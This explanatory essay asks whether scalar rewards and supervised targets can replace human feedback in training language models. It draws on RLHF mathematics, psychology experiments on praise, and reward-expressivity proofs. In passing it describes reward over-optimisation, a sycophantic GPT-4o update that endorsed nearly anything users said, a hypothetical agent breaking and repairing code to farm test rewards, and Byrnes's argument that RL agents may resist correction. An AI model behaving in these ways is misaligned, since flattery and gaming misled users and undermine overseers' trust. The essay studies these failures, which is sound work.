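# Can scalar rewards and supervised signals replace diverse human feedback in training AI models?

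## How language models are trained, and where people come in

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing one token after another. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training is all the training that follows, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

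Almost all of this training uses one of two signals. A supervised signal is a target text that the model learns to reproduce, token by token. A scalar reward is a single number for a response, and training adjusts the model to raise it. People learn from each other by copying and by getting marks, but also through praise, blame, explanations and corrections, often from several people who disagree. Whether the two signals can replace all this depends on how much of a human judgment reaches the model, which is easiest to see by following one request through the stages of training. Suppose someone writes: "My sister hasn't spoken to me since I missed her engagement party. What should I say to her?"

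### Pretraining

A model that has just finished pretraining may not answer the question, because it has learned only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pretrained model completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Given the message about the sister, such a model might add more of the story or a page of forum replies.

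For a text of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the quantity that training tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss:

```
loss = − [ log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]
```

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it, and log is the natural logarithm. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6.

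At this stage the model receives text written by people, including people who once asked strangers about their own sisters and the strangers who replied. The loss reflects almost nothing about the context of the words, such as who gave the advice, whether they meant it or whether it worked, unless the text mentions it. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, class next-token prediction as a kind of imitation. They note that developmental psychologists distinguish copying what an adult does from understanding what the adult is trying to do, and that next-token prediction may only be copying. They suggest this as one possible reason why it needs so much data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on over 200 billion tokens, while an average 12-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million.

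### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Developers mask the request, so its tokens serve as context and only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. For the message about the sister, the target might be a short, sympathetic reply that includes a draft apology.

People used to write most of these targets. Lambert says they wrote about 10,000 for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT adopted. Other models now write most of them because, according to Lambert, a strong model writes better answers at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest problems.

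Training on a single target response leaves out every other good answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that tone, politeness and safety are hard to pin down as one correct response. The loss also doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. If the target's next word is "sorry", the loss for that token depends only on the probability the model gives to "sorry". It would be the same whether the rest of the probability went to "apologies" or to an insult.

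### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Developers sample two replies to the same request from the fine-tuned model. Suppose reply A drafts an apology, reply B recommends waiting until the sister gets in touch, and a rater prefers A. The record then contains the request, both replies and the rater's choice.

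From many such records a second model, the reward model, learns to predict what raters would choose. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

```
P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),    σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

Here x is the request, r(x, A) is the reward model's score for reply A, P(A ≻ B | x) is the chance that a rater prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The chance is 50 per cent if the two replies score equally, 73 per cent if A leads by one point, and 88 per cent if it leads by two. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score does not change it. The reward model is trained to give scores that make the raters'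 choices as probable as possible.

This step loses a lot of information. The rater may have had a reason (waiting looks like sulking, perhaps), but the record has no place for it. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Lambert describes early work in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a win or loss for training. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception, since its loss function required a wider gap in score between responses that were rated further apart. The formula also has no term for who the rater is and, as Liu and colleagues note, assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism.

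The last step trains the language model itself. In this role it goes by the name of policy: a rule, written π, that gives each possible response y to a request x a probability π(y | x). The aim is to find the policy that maximises

```
E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π₀ )
```

The first term is the expected reward, meaning the average score of the responses that the policy writes. In the second, π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The weight λ sets the price of moving away, so a smaller λ lets training move further. (Lambert mostly writes β for this weight, and Liu and colleagues τ.)

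This objective has an exact solution:

```
π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)
```

Under π*, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by λ and flipping its sign gives the divergence between π and π* minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π*.

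For example, suppose the starting model advises a written apology 60 per cent of the time, a phone call 30 per cent and waiting 10 per cent, and that the reward model scores these 1, 2 and 0. With λ = 1, the solution gives the apology 41 per cent, the call 56 and waiting 3. With λ = 0.25, the call rises to more than 96 per cent and waiting falls to almost zero, even though the raters' preferences are the same. In the same way, a modest majority among raters can lead the model to give the majority's preferred reply almost every time.

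Real training only approximates this solution, commonly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which changes the policy in small steps. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is derived by solving the solution's formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = λ log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + λ log Z(x). The Z term is the same for both replies to a request, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same input from raters and still assumes that a single scale of reward lies behind it.

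Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. It happens because a reward model only approximates what raters value, so enough training shifts the policy towards responses that score well for reasons no rater would accept. A good score is therefore weak evidence of a good model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, that endorsed nearly anything users told it. The company withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert in *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, the training run had looked fine on OpenAI's own metrics.

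### AI feedback and verifiable rewards

In AI feedback, another model compares the replies. It reads the two replies to the message about the sister, along with written instructions, such as to prefer the reply less likely to inflame the quarrel, and picks one. Its choice has the same format as a human rater's, so the later steps stay the same. People still contribute indirectly, because they wrote the instructions and the text the judging model learned from, but no person judges these two replies.

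A verifiable reward comes from a program instead of a judge. The program runs a unit test on some code, or compares a final answer with a known one, and returns a number, often just 1 or 0. In *What Broke & Why*, an engineer's account of his own training runs, Verma (2026) uses this difference to sort post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach judgment using a program. The message about the sister shows the limit of verifiable rewards, because a program can check that the reply stays under 150 words but not whether it would mend anything.

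Group relative policy optimisation is a widely used algorithm for this stage. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes it as sampling a group of responses to the same question and rating each one relative to the others. If three of eight attempts at a sum succeed, training makes those three more probable and the other five less so. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The checker also scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same 1 as sound working, and a near miss gets the same 0 as nonsense.

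### How the stages combine

Developers mix these methods, and the mixture has shifted. Lambert sets out three recipes that became reference points:

| Model | Target texts | Preferences | Checked by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | about 10,000, mainly by human writers | human comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 | none |
| Tülu 3 (Ai2, 2024) | about 1 million, mainly by other models | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 prompts |
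| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | over 100,000 to begin with, about 800,000 later, largely filtered output of its own earlier versions | reward models in the final stage | the main stage, run until gains stopped |

Reinforcement learning was still a small part of the compute used to train R1. The online RLHF Book, a continually updated edition of Lambert's text, lists 147,000 GPU hours for it, against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Lambert expects post-training's share of compute to keep growing. Several recipes from 2026 rely even more on models teaching models. Xiaomi, Nvidia and DeepSeek have all trained separate specialist models in different skills and then trained one final model to match them. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten specialists.

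Training on target texts and training on rewards can also produce very different results on the same task. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to follow street directions that used compass points, and were then tested on directions that used left and right. Accuracy per step on the new version started at 80.8 per cent, rose to 91.8 per cent with reinforcement learning, and fell to 1.3 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. Lambert concludes that reinforcement learning finds rules that transfer while fine-tuning memorises. Two test environments (the other was a card game) are limited evidence for such a general conclusion, but a gap that size is hard to attribute to noise.

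### Form, source and plurality

"Can these signals replace human feedback?" runs together three questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether a number or a target text can convey what people say in their feedback. Hillier and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. A teacher can mark it "incorrect", supply the answer 35, or explain that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. The pupil learns what to do differently on the next sum only from the explanation. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, describes a general trade-off in which simple formats are often easier to collect and train on, but they contain less information.

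Another question is whether a program or another model can take the rater's place. If the feedback is only the mark "incorrect", a calculator can produce the same mark as a teacher, and the pupil loses nothing by the switch. No calculator can judge advice about an estranged sister, so replacing the rater there depends on how well a judging model predicts what people would think of the advice.

Another question, plurality, is whether one signal can represent many people who disagree. Some human raters will think that the writer owes an apology, and others that the sister is overreacting. Even if they each wrote a page of careful reasons instead of giving a score, a developer would still have to decide whose view the model should adopt.

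One person can give detailed verbal feedback, but it reflects only that person's view. If a thousand people give only clicks, each contributes almost no information. A judging model can write long critiques with no human rater involved. An experiment showing that one of these kinds of feedback works well may be weak evidence about the others.

No language model trains entirely without people. Pretraining text contains a great deal of recorded human correction, such as forum replies telling the questioner that he is in the wrong, code reviews, angry letters to the editor and advice columns. A model learns from this text before any rater or checker evaluates its output. DeepSeek-R1 also began from a pretrained model, and when developers train on text that other models wrote, those models had learned from people first. An experiment on replacing raters can therefore measure only how much new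 human judgment adds to what is already in the text.

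## How people teach one another with praise, blame and correction

Training on a scalar reward teaches a model to get as much reward as it can. Many twentieth-century psychologists thought people learn from praise in the same way, so a child who gets a smile for sharing her toys should share more, just as a rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more. If praise works that way, a number can in principle replace it. But people may instead treat praise as a message about what they are doing, in which case a learner that only maximizes a number may end up doing something its teacher never wanted.

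Psychologists use the term "evaluative feedback" for reward or punishment that one person gives another to change later behaviour. It includes grades, bonuses, frowns and scoldings.

### Praise as a reward and praise as information

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares these two views using a distinction from reinforcement learning. A reward is how good or bad an experience is in itself, such as the taste of honey. The value of an action is the future reward the learner expects from it, so opening a jar of honey has value because it leads to that taste. If praise is a reward, a child enjoys it and repeats whatever led to it, but if praise is communication, the child takes it as the teacher's opinion that the action has value and adopts that opinion.

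They illustrate the difference with two everyday cases. Maria, a toddler, is trying to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then has to leave, and Maria keeps trying until she gets it open. Allen doesn't care for short, clear sentences at first, but his mentor praises him for writing them. After Allen graduates, his mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way because he now finds it satisfying.

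Plain reward maximisation predicts that both habits will fade. A standard rule for learning from reward is

```
V ← V + α · (r − V)
```

where V is the value the learner currently gives to an action, r is the reward that followed it this time, and α is the learning rate. Suppose Allen's mentor has praised him often enough to bring V up to 1, and that α is 0.2. Once the mentor leaves, every clear sentence earns a reward of 0 and V shrinks by a fifth. After ten such sentences it has dropped to 0.11. Psychologists call this extinction, and it is the right response to a path that no longer leads to honey.

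If Allen treats praise as information, the mentor's silence is not a reward of zero. It is simply no news, so V stays where it was until he learns something that changes his mind. Ho and colleagues think that Allen has also gone a step further than Maria. She has learned that trying is worthwhile because it leads to an open box, whereas he has changed what he finds rewarding in the first place. (A language model keeps its habits after training for a duller reason: developers stop updating its weights, so unpraised responses have no chance to wear the habit down.)

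Treating praise or blame as information also lets a learner get more from each instance. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach a shiny object on the kitchen counter, and his mother, who knows the object is a butcher's knife, scolds him for climbing. A child who thinks about why she scolded him can work out that the counter and the object are off limits too, since reaching them was part of the same plan. A child who only associates the scolding with his surroundings has no more reason to avoid the counter than the nearby refrigerator.

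Some evidence suggests that children's learning outlasts the feedback. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Cooke and colleagues in which children received either stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children were still eating more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. In another experiment, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give some of their winnings to another child, and two weeks later they still did as they had learned.

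The stickers don't fit the theory well, because they worked even though a sticker looks more like a reward than a message. But a child can also read a sticker as a message, which is partly why the two views are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues say that researchers have rarely tested the proposed mechanisms on evaluative feedback itself, and they call the existing evidence circumstantial. Much of it comes from studies of how children imitate.

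Other animals learn well from food and pain, but researchers have found surprisingly few cases of them training each other with social feedback. Such training should be common if social feedback worked the same way as food and pain. In one study, macaque mothers puckered their lips to encourage infants to walk, but the encouraged infants walked significantly more in only one of twelve weeks. Ho and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback is useful mainly when the learner can work out what the teacher means, though they accept that such teaching may just be hard to detect in the wild.

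### How a learner can exploit a teacher's praise

The two views also predict different behaviour while the teacher is still there. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, built a set of experiments around one such difference. The owner of a dog called Fido wants him to walk from the start to the house along a path, keeping off the flowerbeds:

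```
path     path     HOUSE
path     garden   garden
START    garden   garden
```

The right route is up, up, right, right. Suppose the owner praises each correct step (worth +0.5 to the dog), scolds each wrong one (−0.5), and gives a biscuit (+1) when Fido enters the house. She also praises him for leaving the garden, as most owners would. Now suppose Fido goes up, up and right, and then turns down through the flowerbeds and back to the start:

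```
step:        up     up     right   down    down    left    total
feedback:   +0.5   +0.5   +0.5    −0.5    −0.5    +0.5    +1.0
```

The dog is back where he began with one more point, so he can repeat the lap, undoing his progress to be praised for making it again. If the day lasts ten steps, going straight home earns 2.5 points, while one lap followed by the walk home earns 3.5. Computer scientists call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

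How tempting the loop is depends on how much the learner cares about the future. A reward-maximising learner tries to maximise

```
f₁ + γ·f₂ + γ²·f₃ + …
```

where f₁ is the feedback for its next step, f₂ the feedback for the one after, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and no limit on the length of the day, circling forever is worth about 17 points and going home about 2.5. With γ at 0.9, going home narrowly wins. So a short-sighted dog is easier to train, and this matches what researchers found when people trained machines directly with rewards and punishments. According to Ho and colleagues, training succeeded only with learners that cared about immediate reward and ignored the long term.

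The owner could fix the problem by giving Fido nothing until he reaches the house, or by doubling the scoldings so that the lap totals zero. A more general remedy is to make the feedback around every loop add up to zero. If Fido earns 1.5 points for three steps forward, he must lose 1.5 over the three steps back to the start. But the last of those steps takes him out of the flowerbed, which is when his owner wants to praise him.

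A learner that treats feedback as communication has no such problem. It asks which behaviour b the teacher probably has in mind:

```
P(b | feedback so far)  ∝  P(b) · Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, b)
```

P(b) is how likely the learner thought b was before any feedback. Each term in the product is the chance that a teacher who wanted b would have given feedback fᵢ when the learner took action aᵢ in position sᵢ. This learner treats the feedback from each lap as evidence about what the teacher wants, not as reward to collect. Each further scolding at the edge of the flowerbed makes it more certain that it should not step there, so repeating the loop teaches it to stop.

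### What people do when they train a learner

If people think of praise as an incentive, they should avoid creating loops that a learner can repeat for a net reward, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them. In the simplest experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 virtual dogs each take one step on a map, and responded on a sliding scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. The average feedback for a six-step lap added up to +1.20. The researchers also asked participants which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to no feedback, and 35 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. Going by their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile.

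A second group of 80 people did the same task with different labels on the scale. Half could use only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half only verbal feedback (from harsh scolding to strong praise). The type of feedback made almost no difference, as 36 of 40 people created loops with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

People became less generous as a dog improved. In one version, 37 participants trained a single dog over eight days, without knowing that the researchers had scripted its progress. On the last day the dog walked the six-step lap and received an average total of +0.67. In a longer version with 41 new participants, the dog performed perfectly for a week before walking the lap, and the total fell to +0.19, which could not be distinguished from zero. This result fits the communication view least well, though Ho and colleagues point out that praise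 for the correct steps never reached zero and that other loops may have remained. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a 2015 conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues, first reported the data from the 37 participants and from the 39 participants, so the two publications do not count as independent confirmation.

In the most telling experiments, people trained real learning algorithms. In each of three versions, 180 participants each spent ten simulated days teaching one of six algorithms to stay on a path and enter a house. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two inferred what the teacher wanted. The two that inferred the teacher's aim learned the whole task. The reward-maximising algorithms learned to stay on the path but mostly failed to learn to enter the house, because they kept going back to steps that earned praise. Participants didn't respond by praising them less,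 and in the first version they gave slightly more praise to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at collecting extra praise this way.

The results were much the same when the learners made no random moves, and when the dog was replaced by a four-year-old boy, Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. The task was possible, since a simulated teacher that withheld praise until the learner reached the goal, and punished steps into the garden or backwards, could train all six learners.

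This could show that people mean their praise as communication, or only that they are bad at designing incentives. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake, so carelessness could explain a good deal. It is harder to explain by carelessness why participants carried on after watching a learner circle for days. Their feedback also didn't consistently separate correct steps from incorrect ones. The researchers grouped the 39 participants by their pattern of responses and found that 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. The second pattern makes sense as a way to teach where to walk, but a learner can exploit it even more easily than the first.

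These experiments also test only teachers. They show that people give feedback which works on a learner that interprets it, and from this Ho and colleagues infer that children and dogs probably do interpret it. They leave open whether real children ever find such loops in their parents' praise. (Most parents could probably supply an anecdote.)

Standard RLHF mostly avoids this loop because the reward model scores a complete response once, so the learner makes only one choice and has no progress to undo. The loop can occur when developers reward an agent for intermediate steps in a long task. An agent that earns a point each time a failing software test passes could collect more points by repeatedly breaking the code and repairing it.

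RLHF also draws on the communication view when developers fit the reward model, because they treat raters' choices as evidence of what raters want, much as the inferring learner treats the owner's praise. But in the next stage they train the AI model to maximise the resulting score, which is how over-optimisation arises.

### Punishments that cost nothing

People seem to treat punishment as a way to communicate, as well as an incentive. In the experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They also expected a punishment to teach more when the offender could easily work out what it meant. If people thought punishment worked only by hurting, they would expect a harmless one to do nothing.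 The experiments measured what people expect, though, and an offender who receives a harmless punishment may see things differently.

Ho and colleagues describe research in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that he understood why. They also describe a "praise paradox", which Meyer and others studied from the 1980s. Learners usually welcome praise and dislike criticism, but this reverses when they believe the teacher already knows how able they are. A natural explanation is that praise for an easy success suggests the teacher expected very little. A learner that receives only +1 for praise and −1 for criticism cannot tell these situations apart.

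Research on motivation shows a similar split. A reward can make people less interested in an activity they already enjoyed if they see it as an attempt to control them, but more interested if they see it as a sign that they are doing well.

### Approval as a motive

People also care about praise itself. Most of us want others to think well of us and will go to some trouble for it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, calls the drive behind this "approval reward". In *Social drives 2* (2025), he proposes that the human brain has an innate signal that makes it pleasant to believe that people we like or admire are pleased with us, and unpleasant to believe the opposite. He uses it to explain pride, status-seeking and much of our willingness to follow norms.

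On this account, an imagined audience can be enough to provide the reward, which gives a rival explanation of Allen's habit. Perhaps he pictures his old mentor nodding whenever he finishes a clean sentence. If so, the reward never really stopped, and reward maximisation predicts that the habit will last. The communication view and Byrnes's view can both be true of the same person, and the studies of vegetables and donations can't distinguish between them.

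In a later essay, *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes argues that approval reward makes it seem natural to us that an intelligent agent would respect norms and accept correction. An agent without this drive might do neither. He expects powerful agents whose motives come from reinforcement learning to pursue their goals ruthlessly unless someone works out how to give them a similar drive. The argument applies less directly to today's language models, because they learn first from the writing of people who have the drive, and they can reproduce much of those people's behaviour.

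One objection is that approval is itself a reward signal. RLHF already trains models on human approval, so it may seem that developers have built a drive for approval without knowing it. Brain imaging studies give this objection some support, since they find that money and social rewards, such as a smiling face, activate similar regions. Ho and colleagues reply that how the brain registers a reward is separate from what a person infers from it, and a smile can be both pleasant and informative.

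The reward in Byrnes's account also has a different source from the reward in RLHF. It depends on the learner's own beliefs about what other people think, so it can operate when nobody is watching. In RLHF, a reward model supplies the score during training, and the model being trained can raise that score without having beliefs about anyone.

People also flatter, show off and hide their mistakes to win approval they don't deserve. The GPT-4o update that endorsed nearly anything users told it had a similar fault. Building a desire for approval into an AI might bring these vices along with the respect for norms. Byrnes's proposal is also still a hypothesis about the brain. Its main support is that it would explain a wide range of familiar behaviour, which is a reason to take it seriously but much weaker evidence than a test would provide.

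### Training small models on caregivers' reactions

Researchers can't easily isolate what each kind of feedback does for a child. Parents mix praise, questions and corrections in the same conversation, and it would be unethical to withhold one of them for years. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) compares four kinds of feedback by using a small language model in place of the child.

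They began with a two-layer version of GPT-2 and pretrained it on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words that caregivers had said to children. The words came from CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed family conversations. Next they scored the caregivers' replies in these transcripts:

- *Structural alignment* is how far the caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern. If a child says "the dog runs" and the reply is "the cat sleeps too", the child's utterance has two adjacent pairs of word types (article–noun and noun–verb). The reply has both of these and one more, so the score is 2/3.
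- *Communicative feedback* covers acknowledgements such as "okay", which suggest that the caregiver understood, and clarification requests such as "huh?", which suggest the opposite.
- *Semantic contingency* is how close the reply is in meaning to what the child said.
- *Affective feedback* is how warm and approving the reply sounds.

For each kind, a reward model learned to predict the score of the caregiver's reply from the child's utterance. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the small language model to produce utterances that the reward model would score highly. This is RLHF with parents' transcribed replies in place of paid raters' judgments. They repeated each experiment with different random starting points and used a separate classifier to check whether the models' sentences were grammatical.

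The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical, compared with the same model before this training. At 100,000 words the results were too noisy to be useful.

| Feedback used as reward | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Communicative feedback | +3.3 | +2.4 (not significant at 5%) |
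| – clarification requests only | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| – acknowledgements only | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Structural alignment helped most. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because adults speak grammatically, so they are more likely to reuse a child's sentence pattern when it is grammatical. This explanation doesn't require parents to be teaching on purpose. "Huh?" also helped, in line with earlier work by Nikolaus and Fourtassi, while "okay" had no clear effect. Warmth made the models' sentences longer and less grammatical, but it may still help children in other ways, such as by encouraging them to talk more.

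The result for semantic contingency is the most instructive. When a child says "he a lion", a parent may well answer "yes, he's a lion". Because the reply is very close in meaning to the mistake, the mistake earns a high score. Liu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the result but have not yet tested it. If it is right, converting the parent's correction to a number rewarded the error. A child who hears the reply can at least compare the two sentences, but the model in this experiment received only the number. Training on feedback in words would let it see the reply as well.

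However, none of the four rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro, two tests of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A reward trained directly on grammaticality did improve them, but the researchers had trained that reward on sentences from the same two tests, so the improvement mainly shows that the training method can work. The models may have become more grammatical by keeping to safe, simple sentences. Published examples from the structural alignment model include "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "so that is a duck".

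*Towards developmentally plausible rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a speaker model for being understood. The speaker had to convey information to a listener model, and it earned a reward when the listener could then answer a question. Grammatical messages tended to earn more, so the reward contained some information about grammar. Restricting the channel between the models also changed how the speaker wrote. But training on the reward didn't improve the speaker's results on linguistic tests.

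In *Dialogue is not enough to make a communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues concluded that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning modelled on child development was enough to make a small language model communicative. BabyLM is a research competition for models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. The researchers pretrained a small model only on dialogue, then tried several ways to make it more communicative. The model did worse than others on most of the competition's standard tests, but it was good at recognising which line came next in a conversation. Reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation had mixed to harmful effects. Direct preference optimisation made the model better at recognising the next line, so part of the problem may be the training algorithm rather than feedback itself.

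A positive result from these models shows that caregivers' ordinary reactions contain usable information about grammar, and that a simple learner can extract some of it without understanding anyone's intentions. This contributes to an old argument over whether children get any useful evidence about their mistakes, given that parents seldom correct grammar outright. It doesn't show that children learn this way. Liu and colleagues used a single type of model, and their transcripts leave out tone of voice, gaze, gesture and whatever the child was pointing at.

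A negative result is even weaker evidence about children. All of these models are trained to maximise reward, and nothing in the training requires them to take into account why a parent said "huh?". If Ho and colleagues are right, children do take this into account, so feedback that doesn't help a small model could still help a child.

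## What a single number can express, and how much it tells the learner

A number can fail to replace a person's feedback in two ways. There may be no way to assign numbers that would lead a learner to do what the person wants. Or the right numbers may exist, but each carries so little information that training would need impractically many. Both problems can arise even with a single careful rater who knows exactly what she wants.

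### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis, and much of reinforcement learning assumes it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximising reward is also enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence, including language and social intelligence. In one of its examples, an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually set up a pebble-collecting company.

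The claim about ability could be true even if the hypothesis about goals is false. The pebble collector might become brilliant while some of what we want from it still can't be expressed as a reward. Critics add that a brilliant agent that cares only about pebbles might not be desirable. The hypothesis about goals matters more for replacing human feedback, because a teacher usually wants particular behaviour, not just general intelligence.

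### A goal that no simple reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who can influence a learner, Bob, only through rewards (*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*). Alice may describe her task by listing the acceptable ways to behave, by ranking ways to behave, or by ranking the sequences of events that result. Her rewards must be Markov, which means they depend on Bob's current situation (his state) and what he does there, but not on what he did earlier. For each of the three kinds of description, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

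For example, suppose a publisher has a program that edits a book of two chapters. In each chapter the program can use British or American spelling. The publisher doesn't mind which, as long as both chapters match. Let b₁ and a₁ be the rewards for British and American spelling in chapter 1, and b₂ and a₂ the rewards in chapter 2. The program has four possible policies:

| Chapter 1 | Chapter 2 | Total reward |
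|---|---|---|
| British | British | b₁ + b₂ |
| American | American | a₁ + a₂ |
| British | American | b₁ + a₂ |
| American | British | a₁ + b₂ |

The two matching policies together earn exactly as much as the two mismatched ones:

```
(b₁ + b₂) + (a₁ + a₂)  =  (b₁ + a₂) + (a₁ + b₂)
```

Suppose both matching policies earn M, the highest total available. The left side is then 2M, so the right side is 2M too. Neither mismatched policy can earn more than M, so each must earn exactly M. Any reward that makes both matching policies optimal therefore makes the mismatched ones optimal as well.

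The publisher can't even make both matching policies score higher than both mismatched ones, because the matching pair would then have a higher total, and the two totals must be equal. Paying only for British spelling would make American spelling throughout the worst policy, though she likes it as much as British spelling throughout.

In longer tasks, an action may also affect which state comes next, so the totals no longer split up this neatly. The conclusion survives because of how optimal actions work. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total that the learner can get starting from state s. An action a is optimal in s if

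```
r(s, a) + γ · E[ V*(s′) ] = V*(s)
```

where r(s, a) is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount rate. This condition concerns one state at a time and does not depend on what the learner does anywhere else. If always using British spelling is optimal, then British spelling meets the condition in every state that this policy visits, and the same goes for American. So if both policies visit both states, the learner can take British from one policy and American from the other, and every choice it makes is still optimal.

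Abel and colleagues prove the reverse of this case, in which the learner must take a different action in each of two states. They also give the example of a walker on a grid who may choose any direction but must always go in that direction.

Rewards also can't express a preference about situations that never arise. A shop owner may want a cashier who wouldn't steal if he were alone with the till. If someone is always watching, an honest cashier and a dishonest one behave identically and earn identical rewards. People care what others would have done even when the result is the same, and this is much of what we mean by calling someone trustworthy. Developers can partly address the problem by creating the situation during training, if they think of it.

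To see how common inexpressible goals are, Abel and colleagues generated random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some lists had no reward that captured them, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. The exact proportions are not very informative, because people's actual goals are not random lists. More practically, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or establish that none exists. But even if a goal can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. Designers therefore need to know where the learner will operate, and chatbot developers seldom do.

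### Adding memory

The publisher can solve her problem by letting the program remember what it did. Chapter 2 then becomes two states, and she can reward them differently:

```
state                           British   American
chapter 2, after British           1          0
chapter 2, after American          0          1
```

With no reward for chapter 1, both matching policies earn 1 and both mismatched ones earn 0. The proof no longer applies because it relied on British spelling in chapter 2 earning the same reward regardless of chapter 1.

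Adding memory to the state can make learning harder. If the state includes every earlier choice, the number of possible states doubles with each chapter. Chapter 10 has 512 possible states and chapter 30 has more than 500 million, so the learner almost never meets the same state twice and can't learn by repetition. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the entire history are a reasonable target for learning. The publisher's program would only need to remember the spelling of the first chapter, but someone must already understand the goal to know what the program can safely forget.

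Language models avoid most of this problem within a single response. Because a reward model scores complete responses, it can penalise one that switches spelling halfway through. It can also generalise to texts outside its training data, so it doesn't need to be trained on every possible history.

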